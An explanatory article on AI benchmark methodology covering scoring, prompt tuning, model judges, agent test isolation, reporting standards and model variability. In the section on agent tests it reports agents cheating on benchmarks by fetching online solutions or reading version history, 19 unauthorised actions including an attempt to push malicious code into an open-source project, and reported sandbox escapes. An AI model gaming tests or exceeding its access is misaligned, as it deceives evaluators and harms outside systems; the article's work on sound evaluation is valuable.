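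Scoring should be the easiest layer to hold constant, but scoring errors can be large. Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring bug in one agent benchmark that caused Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance to be underestimated by 16%. On CORE-Bench, a rule that accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers caused Opus 4.5's to be underestimated by 17%. Laboratories also sometimes use the same name for different quantities. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Batzner and colleagues calculated it for Llama 2 7B in two ways from the same total error, and got 5.47 when averaging over tokens and 8.79 when averaging over words. A reader who saw both numbers labeled only "perplexity" would think that one model was much worse than the other.

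The last layer is aggregation, which combines the item scores into one figure. For a risk assessment, the International Network suggests using worst-case statistics instead of the mean, because a model that is safe on average can still fail badly on a few items.

### Identical conditions or best performance

Two laboratories that agreed on every layer would get comparable results, but those results could badly understate what a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing power used for training. Elicitation techniques include better prompts, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of a model criticise each other's work.

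The International Network's rule allows for this by requiring identical scoring but letting prompts and settings vary. How much they should vary depends on the purpose of the test.

For agents, Epoch AI similarly considers one standard scaffold usually good enough for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for measuring the most a model can do. It also warns that adapting the scaffold to each model can turn into optimising for the test. Laboratories that tune separately for each model can limit this by standardising the search, for example by trying the same number of prompts for each. Otherwise, the model that was tuned most is likely to score highest.

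Tuning can also cause overfitting. Suppose a laboratory tries 20 prompts on 100 items, and the model's true accuracy is 70% with all of them. By luck, some prompts will score above 70% on these items and some below. If the luck is independent from one prompt to the next, the best of the 20 will score about 78% on average. The laboratory would then report an eight-point gain from a choice that made no difference. In practice the inflation is usually smaller, because a model tends to get the same items right or wrong under different prompts.

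The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of items and report the score on another. The International Network recommends a three-way split:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for trying things out and reading the model's replies
- a tuning set of 70–80% of the items, for choosing between prompts and settings
- an evaluation set of 20–30%, for the final result only

No item may be in more than one set, and the evaluators should not look at the evaluation set during tuning. In the example, the winning prompt would then have an expected score of 70% on the evaluation set, because its luck on the tuning items would not carry over. The Network calls failing to separate the data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

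The percentages are only a rule of thumb, as the Network itself says, and the absolute number of items for tuning is usually what matters. Splitting a small benchmark makes the scores on each part less precise. A quarter of GPQA-Diamond is about 50 questions, so each one would be worth two percentage points.

### Checking a model that acts as judge

A summary or an essay has no answer key, because there are many ways to say the same thing. Language models are the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing, so evaluators often use one as a judge, with a rubric that describes what each grade requires. The choice of judge can change the score considerably, so the protocol has to fix the judge's exact version, its prompt and its rubric.

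It also has to show that the judge's grades agree with people's grades. Dubois and colleagues describe a procedure for automatic checks of transcripts that works equally well for grading answers. The judge first grades everything. The evaluators then draw a sample that includes answers with each grade and some borderline cases. People grade the sample, ideally without seeing the judge's grades or knowing what result the researchers expect. Where the grade is a matter of opinion, several people should grade each answer, because they will often disagree.

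Suppose people and a judge each grade the same 200 randomly chosen answers. The people accept 120 of them. The judge accepts 130, including 114 that the people accepted. The judge's precision is 114 out of 130, or 88%, and its recall is 114 out of 120, or 95%. Even with these scores, the judge overstates the pass rate by five points, giving 65% where the people give 60%. If it then passes 70% of 5,000 further answers of the same kind, subtracting the five points gives a better estimate of 65%. The Network recommends a more refined form of this correction, prediction-powered inference. The correction needs a random sample, so evaluators who deliberately included extra borderline cases have to weight the sample first.

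The judge can only be expected to agree with experts about as often as they agree with each other. If two experts agree on only 85% of the answers, a judge that agrees with each of them 85% of the time performs about as well as a third expert. Judges also have biases that a single agreement figure can hide. Dubois and colleagues mention a preference for longer answers and, in some cases, for answers from the judge's own model or similar ones. The second bias is especially problematic when one of the companies being compared made the judge. A laboratory that replaces its judge with a newer model has to repeat the whole check.

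### Internet access, shortcuts and isolation in tests of agents

An agent can do things that a test's designers did not foresee, so the test protocol also has to specify what the agent may do, including whether it may use the internet. In 2025, NIST found that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify either, and NIST learned of the difference from transcripts the other evaluators had published. NIST decided to run coding tests fully offline. In cybersecurity tests, it lets agents install software packages and visit a list of approved sites, because human specialists look things up too.

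The main danger of an open internet connection is that the agent finds the answers. On Cybench, NIST found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge using a solution from the web, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. The effect can be larger elsewhere. NIST reports that models' performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI, another evaluator, blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks. Agents can also take shortcuts offline. On SWE-bench Verified, some agents looked through the project's version history, which contained information about the code's future state.

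The UK's AISI calls such behaviour cheating. Its definition, quoted by CyberScoop, covers any action outside the task's scope or against its rules that reaches the goal by an unintended route. The word does not necessarily imply an intention to deceive. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI saw no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, however, had found that more capable models generally cheated more on impossible versions of common benchmarks. The two results may be compatible, since cheating is the only way to score on an impossible task.

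Evaluators can close some loopholes in advance by removing old versions of the code, restoring the scoring tests to their original state before grading, and adding tests that the agent never sees. They also have to state the rules clearly. In one security test, NIST had told agents not to look up "any additional information" about a software flaw, although it considered downloading the software's source code reasonable. This put agents that obeyed the rule strictly at a disadvantage. The new rule permits the source code and forbids published analyses of the flaw. Evaluators also need to enforce the rules, or models that break them will score higher than models that follow them. NIST suggests discarding the affected attempts if violations are rare, and building an automatic check into the scoring if they are common.

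Evaluators discover most of this by reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. There are usually too many to read in full, so Dubois and colleagues recommend deliberately choosing some successes, some failures, attempts that hit a limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. They then use software to search the rest for the same patterns. In their Cybench study, they first searched for phrases such as "sorry" and "not able", but this missed many refusals because the models worded them differently. They replaced the search with a language model that sorted each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. Such a model needs to be checked against human labels, as does a model used as a judge. NIST found that its reviewing models were more reliable when given the intended solution. It started with models that flagged too much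 so that people could remove the false alarms.

Reading transcripts can reveal that a score is too low as well as too high. Kirgis and colleagues studied a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from airline customers, who are played by a second language model. They found errors and ambiguities in the tasks, and concluded that the published method had understated the agents' pass^5 performance by nearly 50%.

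The test environment also has to keep the agent away from outside systems. AISI ran one round of tests with open internet access and the models' cyber safeguards off, to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions in that round, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, and a human maintainer rejected it. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* also mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face's platform. A protocol for agents should therefore specify which systems the agent can reach and who can stop the test, and it should require network controls, not only prompt instructions, to enforce the access limits.

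### A protocol for a 500-item test

The following protocol is for a simpler case, a multiple-choice science test without tools. A laboratory wants to compare two models, A and B, each with a prompt that suits it.

| Layer | Setting |
|---|---|
| Items | Version 1.0 of the test; 500 questions, four options each, in the order of the original file |
| Split | 5 exploratory, 370 tuning and 125 evaluation items, chosen at random within each subject; a saved list gives the full text of the items in each set |
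| Models and access | One dated version of each model, through its developer's own service; all runs within one week |
| Prompt | Three candidates: the question alone; the question with an instruction to reason step by step; the question with an instruction to rule out wrong options first. All three ask for a last line with "Answer:" and one letter. No solved examples and no system message |
| Tuning | One attempt per item with each candidate; for each model, keep the candidate with the highest accuracy |
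| Sampling | Temperature 1, top-p 1, no top-k limit |
| Reasoning effort | High for both models |
| Attempts | Four per evaluation item |
| Scaffold and tools | None; no internet access |
| Budget | At most 64,000 tokens and 20 minutes per reply |
| Safeguards | On, as for ordinary customers; a refusal scores 0 |
| Technical errors | Repeat the request until a reply arrives; a reply that reaches the token or time limit scores 0 |
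| Scoring | Software reads the letter after the last "Answer:" and compares it with the key; 1 for a match, otherwise 0 |
| Check on scoring | Two people read every reply without a readable letter; if the rule is at fault, they correct it and rescore both models |
| Aggregation | Mean of the four attempts for each item, then the mean of the 125 items |
| Report | Both means with 95% confidence intervals; separate counts of refusals and of replies that reached a limit |

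Tuning takes 2,220 replies (370 items, three prompts and two models), and the final evaluation takes 1,000. The laboratory saves the list of items because Batzner and colleagues found that a seed alone did not reproduce the same selection in HELM. The token limit is generous because a lower one would penalise a model for reasoning at length. Setting both models to "high" effort is the weakest point of the comparison, since two developers may mean quite different amounts of reasoning by "high". The laboratory could report the average number of tokens per reply so that readers can judge the difference.

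A different purpose would change several rows. A company choosing a model for a prompt it already has would have nothing to tune, so it could use that one prompt and all 500 items. A government that wants to know the most a model can do might turn off the safeguards, allow tools and count an item as solved if any of the four attempts succeeds. It would then need a different kind of question, because random guessing would score 68% on four-option questions with four attempts each.

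## What should an evaluation report contain, and what do reports leave out?

Suppose the laboratory with the 500-item test follows its protocol exactly but publishes only "Model A: 78%". Another laboratory could not repeat the test from this result alone, and a buyer could not tell whether 78% is good. Outsiders also could not rule out that the laboratory ran the test five times and published the best result.

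Two kinds of reporting standard address this problem. A checklist sets out what a report should explain, such as why a test is relevant to a particular danger. A schema is a fixed set of named fields that software can read, so a program can collect and compare thousands of results. Schemas suit details such as the temperature setting, which are quick to record but can be impossible to recover later.

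### Checklists for written reports

When AI companies release a model, many publish a model report (also called a system card) with the results of their safety tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote a checklist for one part of these reports: the benchmarks that help show whether a model could assist someone in making chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and arrived at 28 criteria in six groups:

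- threat relevance: the ability and the threat that the test is about, the scores that would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and a sample question with an answer
- test construction and grading: the number and type of questions, the origin of the answer key, and how people or software graded the answers
- elicitation: the exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and the prompts and tools
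- performance: average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions
- baseline: how people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison
- interpretation: the overall conclusion, the results that would have changed it, predictions for the near future, the time allowed for studying the results before release, and any disagreements

Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and a fuller version, worth one point. For the number of questions, the minimum is to state how many the model answered. If those were only part of a longer test, a full point also requires the length of the original and how the evaluators chose the subset. The information has to be in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper.

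The criterion on scores is especially useful. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a developer that, before testing a model on laboratory troubleshooting, registers a threshold of 60%, the score of science undergraduates. A lower score would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, and a higher one would call for more testing. Without a threshold set in advance, the developer could describe a score of 65% as reassuring.

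STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for a badly designed test by describing it fully. A high mark also does not mean the model is safe.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to the reports for three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human or automated graders, which leaves 23 to count. For 16 of these, at least one report met the minimum on at least one test, but no report did for the other seven. No report included a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, or a concrete statement of the results that would have changed its conclusion. Individual tests met fewer criteria than the combined figure suggests. The best-documented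 test in the Gemini report met 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to it, at least in part, and the best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23.

One of their examples is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single right answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so there seemed to have been no progress. The test's makers later ran both models on the harder version they recommend, in which the model must find every right answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, but not that this could affect the comparison, so a reader without specialist knowledge would have had no reason to suspect that the easier version might be hiding an improvement.

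All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and grading a report against it takes some judgement. They reduced the risk of bias by having two people grade most of the tests independently and by sending the results to the companies for objections. The sample was small and consisted of companies that already published more than most, so the findings reflect good practice in early 2025, not the industry as a whole today.

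Audit Cards, a related proposal by Staufer and colleagues (2025), cover the circumstances of an evaluation. According to McCaslin and colleagues, these include limits on resources, such as computing equipment and access to data, and independent review, such as audit trails. If an outside evaluator finds no dangerous ability in a model but had three days and could not turn off the safeguards, the finding is weak evidence of safety. Readers could not tell this from a list of prompts and scores.

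### Registering the plan before the test

Even a detailed report can mislead if its writers chose what to include after seeing the results. Suppose a developer compares its model with an equally good rival on ten benchmarks. By luck, its model will probably come out ahead on about five, and the developer can publish only those.

Researchers in medicine and psychology use preregistration to prevent this. Before they collect any data, they file their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis in a registry that records the date. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, adapt the practice to AI with a protocol in six phases:

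1. setting the goals
2. designing the evaluation
3. planning the project
4. collecting the data
5. analysing the data
6. drawing conclusions and reviewing the work

The evaluators register their plan, publicly or privately, at the end of phase 3. At the end of phase 6, they file the final report with the plan and explain every deviation from it. For the 500-item test, the laboratory would register its three candidate prompts, the split of the items and the rule for averaging. If it later found an error in the answer key, it could drop the affected question but would have to report the change.

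Some researchers object that preregistration takes too much work at the start and leaves no room for exploration. Carro and colleagues reply that evaluators would have to do most of this work later anyway, and that it is cheaper to discover a shortage of test items before paying for the runs. Evaluators may still explore, as long as they label the exploratory work. The protocol takes more effort than a report written at the end because evaluators must document every phase. Carro and colleagues advise against it for routine tests with settled methods, purely exploratory work and evaluations on very short timelines. The last exception is a large one because, as McCaslin and colleagues note, companies often test for dangerous abilities under intense time pressure before a release. That is also when a company has most to gain from selecting favourable results.

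A registration date is also weaker evidence in AI than in medicine that the plan came before the results. A clinical trial can take years, so it is hard to run one in secret and register it afterwards. An evaluator can finish a benchmark run in an afternoon, look at the score and then register the plan. Carro and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers could discourage this by asking for changes to the plan, since an already completed test would not include them. This works only if someone outside reviews the plan. If the registration is private, everyone else has to trust the few people who saw it.

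### The Every Eval Ever record

The Every Eval Ever schema of Batzner and colleagues is meant for software. Each record describes one evaluation run of one model and has five blocks of data:

- source metadata: who produced the result, and whether the contributor ran the test or copied the figure from a paper or leaderboard
- model information: which model it was, and which company's service or which software ran it
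- general configuration: the settings used to generate the replies
- evaluation results: the score, its uncertainty and how to read it
- instance-level data: an optional file with the prompt, reply and score for each item

Outside these blocks, the record has an identifier for the run, its dates, and the name and version of the harness. The table below is an invented record for model A's result on the 500-item test, in plain words instead of the schema's code.

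| Block | Field | Sample value | What goes wrong if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the blocks | Run identifier | A unique code | Two runs with the same settings look like one run entered twice |
| Outside the blocks | Harness | Name and version number | Readers cannot tell whether a gap comes from the software, as it did for LLaMA 65B |
| Source metadata | Evaluator | Laboratory X, a third party | A developer's own result looks the same as an independent one |
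| Source metadata | Type of source | Evaluation run | A figure copied from a paper looks like a new measurement |
| Model information | Model | Model A, with the date of the version | A change in the score after an update looks like a testing error |
| Model information | Access | The developer's own service | A hosting company's fault looks like a weakness of the model |
| General configuration | Generation settings | Temperature 1; top-p 1; at most 64,000 tokens; reasoning on | Another laboratory has to guess, and might set a token limit that cuts off answers |
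| Evaluation results | Dataset | Version 1.0; 125 evaluation items | Readers assume that the model answered all 500 questions |
| Evaluation results | Metric | Accuracy, from 0 to 1; higher is better; mean of four attempts | Readers may take an average for the share of items solved at least once |
| Evaluation results | Score | 0.78 | There is no result to report |
| Evaluation results | Uncertainty | Standard error 0.033 | A two-point lead over model B looks meaningful when chance could easily explain it |
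| Instance-level data | File of replies | 500 replies, with a checksum | Nobody can check the scoring or find the questions on which two laboratories disagree |

A report should record whether higher or lower scores are better, even if this seems obvious. A score of 0.31 is good on a scale of how toxic a model's replies are but poor on a programming test, and software that reads thousands of results can't tell which direction is better unless it is recorded.

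Most existing results come with only a few of these details. In May 2026, Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each field was filled in across the 31 formats in their collection. The model's name was always given, and an identifier for the metric was given 77% of the time. The company or service that ran the model was given 27% of the time, and the temperature and token limit were each given 23% of the time. These averages give every format equal weight, however many results it supplied. Across individual results, the company or service was missing or unknown about 99% of the time. One source, the research-paper site alphaXiv, supplied 71% of the results.

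The project also forbids changes to records it has accepted. To correct a mistake, a contributor adds a new record, and the two records then refer to each other. If the underlying data were faulty, the maintainers mark the record as retracted and give a reason, but do not delete it. Anyone can therefore check an older study against the data it used. The checksum, a short code calculated from the contents of the file of replies, shows whether someone has since altered the file.

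This rule applies only to the shared collection. If a laboratory deletes its own logs, others can still quote its score but cannot examine it, and running the test again may be expensive or, if the developer has withdrawn the model, impossible. Batzner and colleagues' middle estimate is that reproducing about 230,000 results in their collection would cost roughly $221,000, excluding repeated runs, tests of agents and human grading. Storing the replies would usually be much cheaper, so it makes sense for a laboratory to keep them for as long as anyone relies on the score.

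### From a benchmark's name to a single score

A record of one run does not include what the benchmark is supposed to measure or what its known weaknesses are. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public platform that adds this information. The platform takes its run data from Every Eval Ever and its benchmark descriptions from Auto-BenchmarkCards, a tool in which a language model drafts each description from the benchmark's paper and online files. Two public catalogues supply facts about the models, such as release dates and sizes.

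Joining these sources is hard because they use different names for the same thing. One may list a model as "gpt-4", another as "gpt-4-0613" and a third as "OpenAI GPT-4". The software removes differences in spelling and punctuation, looks up the result in a list of known names and attaches a standard identifier. It also keeps the original name so that readers can see which version someone tested.

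Each score then gets a path with five levels:

1. family: a group of related benchmarks
2. composite: a collection that someone presents together, if there is one
3. benchmark: a particular dataset with its scoring method
4. split: a part of the benchmark, such as algebra or one programming language
5. metric: the rule that produced the number

Reuel and colleagues use the example of a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH. The path for this score consists of the benchmark family (MATH), the collection (from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models), the benchmark (MATH-500), the part of the benchmark (advanced mathematics), and the metric (accuracy). Without the path, a reader might compare the 99.4% with another model's score on MATH Level 5, a different and harder selection from the same family.

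The path also separates averages from individual scores. Stanford's HELM record for a November 2024 version of GPT-4o lists a mean score of 63.4% over five benchmarks and a score of 71.3% on one of them, MMLU-Pro. The platform splits the record into six results and marks the mean as a summary so that it is not compared as a sixth benchmark. It also keeps HELM's name for the MMLU-Pro metric, which counts correct answers after step-by-step reasoning, instead of relabelling it as plain accuracy.

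Two scores with the same path may still come from different prompts or token limits, so the platform shows a warning when settings are missing or when reporters give different scores. Researchers can see which fields are involved, and policymakers get a plain sentence saying, for example, that nobody has documented how the model was prompted.

### What the audit of June 2026 found

Reuel and colleagues used the platform to audit public reporting as of 4 June 2026. The collection held about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Software checked every result for missing information. The four headline figures measure different things.

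**Missing settings.** The audit grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% of these lacked at least one setting from a minimal list. For ordinary tests, the list contains only the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. For agents, it also includes the harness and the agent's plan and limits, and no agent result included the plan or the limits. The other 3.5% are not necessarily reproducible, because the list omits the prompt, which another laboratory would certainly need.

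Some settings counted as missing may have been published elsewhere. Many of the results come from leaderboards, where the software reads a table of scores and may miss settings described on a separate page. The figure therefore measures what accompanies a score when it circulates, which is usually all that a reader sees, and may overstate how much evaluators leave unpublished.

The audit could compare the developer's own report with an independent one for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The developers' reports included none of the basic settings, while the independent reports included 16.6% of them on average. This is better evidence of a difference between the two groups than the overall figure, because the models and benchmarks are the same. But the results may have reached the collection by different routes, some of which lose more detail than others.

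**Thin documentation.** The median benchmark's documentation was 10.7% complete. This score is an average over 28 fields, including the benchmark's purpose, scoring and known limitations, and is equivalent to about three complete fields. Of the four figures, this is the weakest evidence about the people who make benchmarks, because most of the information comes from Auto-BenchmarkCards, which had descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Two thirds of the benchmarks lacked a description, so the median fell among them. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the rest 11%. The median therefore largely reflects how many benchmarks the tool had covered, and the missing facts may well be in the original papers.

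Even when a benchmark is well documented, readers may learn little about how a particular laboratory ran it. MMLU-Pro had 26 of its 28 documentation fields filled in, but 98% of the 5,079 results on it lacked the temperature or the token limit.

**Single sources.** In one collection of evaluation results, 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had a result from only one party. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because second results may exist outside the collection. The single source was usually an outside tester whose result nobody has checked. Developer-only results made up 15.1% on benchmarks for agents, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

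**Diverging scores.** Where several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, their scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range (five points on a scale from 0 to 100) in 94 of 181 groups, or 51.9%. Reuel and colleagues also give a figure of 7.2% for all model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporter, but most of those pairs, which number about 900, probably had no shared metric that the software could compare. So 51.9% is the better estimate of how often comparable scores diverge, although it comes from only 181 groups, which are unlikely to be typical of the whole collection.

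The 5% threshold does not account for chance. On a benchmark with 40 questions, three differing answers are enough to exceed it, while on one with 5,000 questions, a gap below 5% could be a real disagreement. The acceptable difference depends on the test, so the figure does not measure the share of results that are wrong.

Some of the divergences may also come from errors in matching names. Reuel and colleagues checked 200 names of each kind by hand and found that the software had identified 98.3% of the models correctly, 86.7% of the metrics and 77.4% of the benchmarks. The software creates a false disagreement if it merges two different benchmarks, while splitting one benchmark in two hides a second reporter and raises the share of single sources. Even a correct match can be too broad. In one of their examples, Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro and Arcadia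 Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the 41-point gap could mean that the two organisations tested different sizes.

Finally, the collection overrepresents English-language benchmarks and the largest models. It grows through contributions and scraping, so nobody knows how its results differ from results outside it. These limits affect the exact percentages more than the general finding that published scores rarely come with the settings needed to reproduce them. Batzner and colleagues found the same in the underlying data, even when they weighted small and large sources equally.

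### Do reporting standards work?

McCaslin and colleagues argue partly from precedents in other fields, mainly CONSORT, a checklist for reports of clinical trials that covers items such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. They believe CONSORT has helped medicine, as preregistration has helped the social sciences and reproducibility checklists have helped machine learning. They do not say by how much, which a company would want to know before taking on the extra work.

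The effect of a reporting checklist is also hard to measure. The simplest method is to compare journals that have adopted one with journals that haven't, but the adopters may already have had stricter editors. Comparing the same journal before and after adoption is better, although its reporting might have improved anyway. The most convincing design would randomly assign papers to use the checklist or not. All three designs would measure how complete the reports are. It would take a separate study to find out whether the trials themselves got better or doctors made better decisions.

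Carro and colleagues cite research in other sciences in which preregistration tended to reduce false positives (reported effects that are not real). The incentive to publish favourable results is much the same in AI, so preregistration would probably help there too. The benefit may be smaller, because AI evaluators can easily run a test before they register it.

There is little direct evidence on whether reporting checklists improve AI reports. The three model reports that Reed and colleagues graded came out before STREAM, so they can serve as a baseline. Grading the same companies' newer reports would show whether they now include the missing items. An improvement would not prove that the checklist was responsible, since Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed anyway.

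Uptake is the more immediate problem. Reuel and colleagues observe that evaluators have not widely adopted documentation that they must fill in by hand. McCaslin and colleagues, however, say that standards like the reproducibility checklist introduced in 2019 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, have spread across the field's conferences. Both can be true, because a conference can make authors complete a checklist before it considers their paper, whereas a company that publishes its own model report does not have to satisfy an editor. Checklists for model reports may therefore make little difference unless customers, regulators or a code of practice require them.

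### Burden, form-filling and secrecy

The most common objection is the work involved. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit this work by asking only for information that a careful evaluator would already have. They wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. They also provide a three-page template and let a company describe a threat once and refer back to that description for each test.

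Batzner and colleagues reduce the work further in two ways. They require few fields, so an old result with no known temperature can still be included, with the gap visible. They also provide converters that turn the logs of three widely used harnesses (HELM, EleutherAI's and the UK AISI's Inspect) into finished records, so a laboratory that already uses one of these has little to type. But a converter can only copy what is in the log, and accepting partial records makes it easy to go on leaving things out. The audit's figures partly reflect this choice, since a stricter collection would have looked much more complete but contained far fewer results.

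Another objection is that companies will fill in the forms without telling anyone anything useful. McCaslin and colleagues make empty answers easier to spot by asking narrower questions. They ask about the question-writers' experience and whether anyone independent reviewed the answer key, rather than how the developers made the test, which could be answered "with expert input". Reuel and colleagues worry that a company might present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation. They give no grades or pass marks for this reason, but accept that they cannot entirely prevent the misreading. Their tool has a related weakness, because it checks that the descriptions of benchmarks are accurate but not that they include what matters most.

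The need for secrecy is the most serious objection to publishing details of tests for dangerous abilities. A detailed question about modifying a virus, or the prompts that got a model to answer it, could help a reader who wants to cause harm. Developers may also regard their elicitation methods as trade secrets and worry that published questions will end up in training data. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers black out the sensitive parts of a sample question but leave enough to show how difficult it is. Reed and colleagues add that publishing one question carries much less risk of contamination than publishing the whole test.

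A developer can put details that must stay out of the public report altogether in what amounts to a restricted annex, and give it to an independent body such as a government AI institute. That body then states publicly what it has seen and whether, for example, the elicitation followed good practice. Under STREAM, a developer that does this loses no marks for the omission. The public has to rely on the body's statement instead of the evidence, so the value of the arrangement depends on the body's expertise and its independence from the developer.

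## How does a model differ from a product with a fixed specification?

A tensile test on a steel bar relies on four assumptions. The steel stays the same from day to day, everyone means the same thing by tensile strength, the bars the laboratory breaks represent the rest of the batch, and the steel behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. These assumptions let a builder rely on a figure that someone else measured on another bar. Model A's 78% on the 500-item science test is useful to a buyer only to the extent that the same assumptions hold for model A.

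### Does the model stay the same?

A language model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, often hundreds of billions of them, and they stay fixed unless somebody changes them. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable next token, so the same weights and prompt should always produce the same reply, but in practice the replies often differ.

Runs of the same model can differ partly because computers round. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. It rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but a reply takes billions of such sums, and their order depends on how the software divides the work among the parts of the chip. Providers also process several customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on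 how busy the service is and can change how the chip divides the sums, so other customers' requests can affect a reply. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists rounding, batch size and the scheduling of work on the chip as reasons why runs differ at temperature zero.

These differences are tiny and usually have no effect, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can reverse the tokens' order. The model then continues from a different word, and a long chain of reasoning may end in a different answer. An operator with its own machines can remove most of this variation by making the software add in the same order whatever the batch size, though this usually makes it slower. A customer of an online service normally can't do this, and with many reasoning models can't even set the temperature to zero, so some of the variation is deliberate.

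Two hosts can also run the same weights and get different results, as Epoch AI found for every open model it tried. Besides errors and cut-off replies, the causes include some that a customer can't easily see. A host may save memory by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, but 4 bits can represent only 16 different values, compared with about 65,000 for 16 bits, so the host has to round the weights heavily. Another cause is the template that marks where the user's message begins and ends. If a host uses slightly different markers from those in training, the model receives an unfamiliar input. Hosts may also choose different defaults for settings that the customer leaves out. Because both hosts can truthfully advertise the same model, a buyer needs test results for the service it will use, not just for the weights.

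Updates are a bigger problem, because the system may change while its name stays the same. On many services, a name without a date refers to the developer's currently preferred version, which the developer can replace at any time. The developer can also change the hidden instructions at the start of each conversation, the safety filters or the default reasoning effort without changing the weights. A company that buys a model in June may therefore get a different system from the one a laboratory tested in March. Asking for a dated version reduces this risk, although the software that runs it may still change.

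Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating evaluations over time to catch such changes. For example, a laboratory could rerun the same 200 items every month. A single changed reply would mean little, since replies vary anyway. The laboratory would have to compare success rates over many items and allow for chance. It would also have to keep the items private, because a later version might otherwise have been trained on them.

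### What do the test questions represent?

Tensile strength has an exact formula, but ability in science does not. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define precisely what they want to measure, state what the definition leaves out, and measure each component of the ability separately. "Ability to answer graduate-level science questions" could include remembering facts, calculating and reading diagrams. Two models could both score 78% even if one has an excellent memory but calculates poorly and the other has the opposite strengths.

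Sampling also differs. A steel mill tests a sample of bars because bars vary and the tests break them. Copies of a model's weights are identical, so testers sample inputs instead. They cannot draw these at random because there is no list of everything people might type. Benchmark developers write the questions they can think of or collect those they can find. Testers can use the statistics of random sampling to estimate how a model would do on more questions of that kind, but not how closely those questions resemble a customer's.

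Engineers can also predict how a steel bar will behave under loads they haven't tested, since a bar that holds ten tonnes will hold nine. Test results for a model are harder to extend this way because the model may answer one question correctly and get a nearly identical one wrong.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how consistently 18 models answer 544 prompts that most people would find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and Kelly and colleagues ran each prompt repeatedly on every model. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when a family counted only if the model was right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants. On that stricter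 measure, the best model scored 92.4% and the weakest of the 18 about 19%.

Some of that drop would occur even if the variants were no harder than the original. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would get four in a row right 89% of the time. The lower figure is still the relevant one for a company that wants to leave a task entirely to the model.

But the 86% comes from questions chosen to expose weak spots, so it is not an estimate for easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Choosing questions that models have failed also introduces some luck. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) chose very difficult expert questions this way and found that models sometimes answered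 them correctly when asked again, which they attributed partly to randomness in the models' replies.

Rewording an instruction can also turn a success into a failure. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model write five versions of every task in two agent benchmarks, with the typos, abbreviations and missing words of a hurried user. A formal question about the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower became a note ending in "latest census pls". Some models lost much more accuracy than others, and the newest generally did only modestly better than older ones. The same agents still performed well when the researchers made one in five tool calls fail, or changed the names and date formats in a database.

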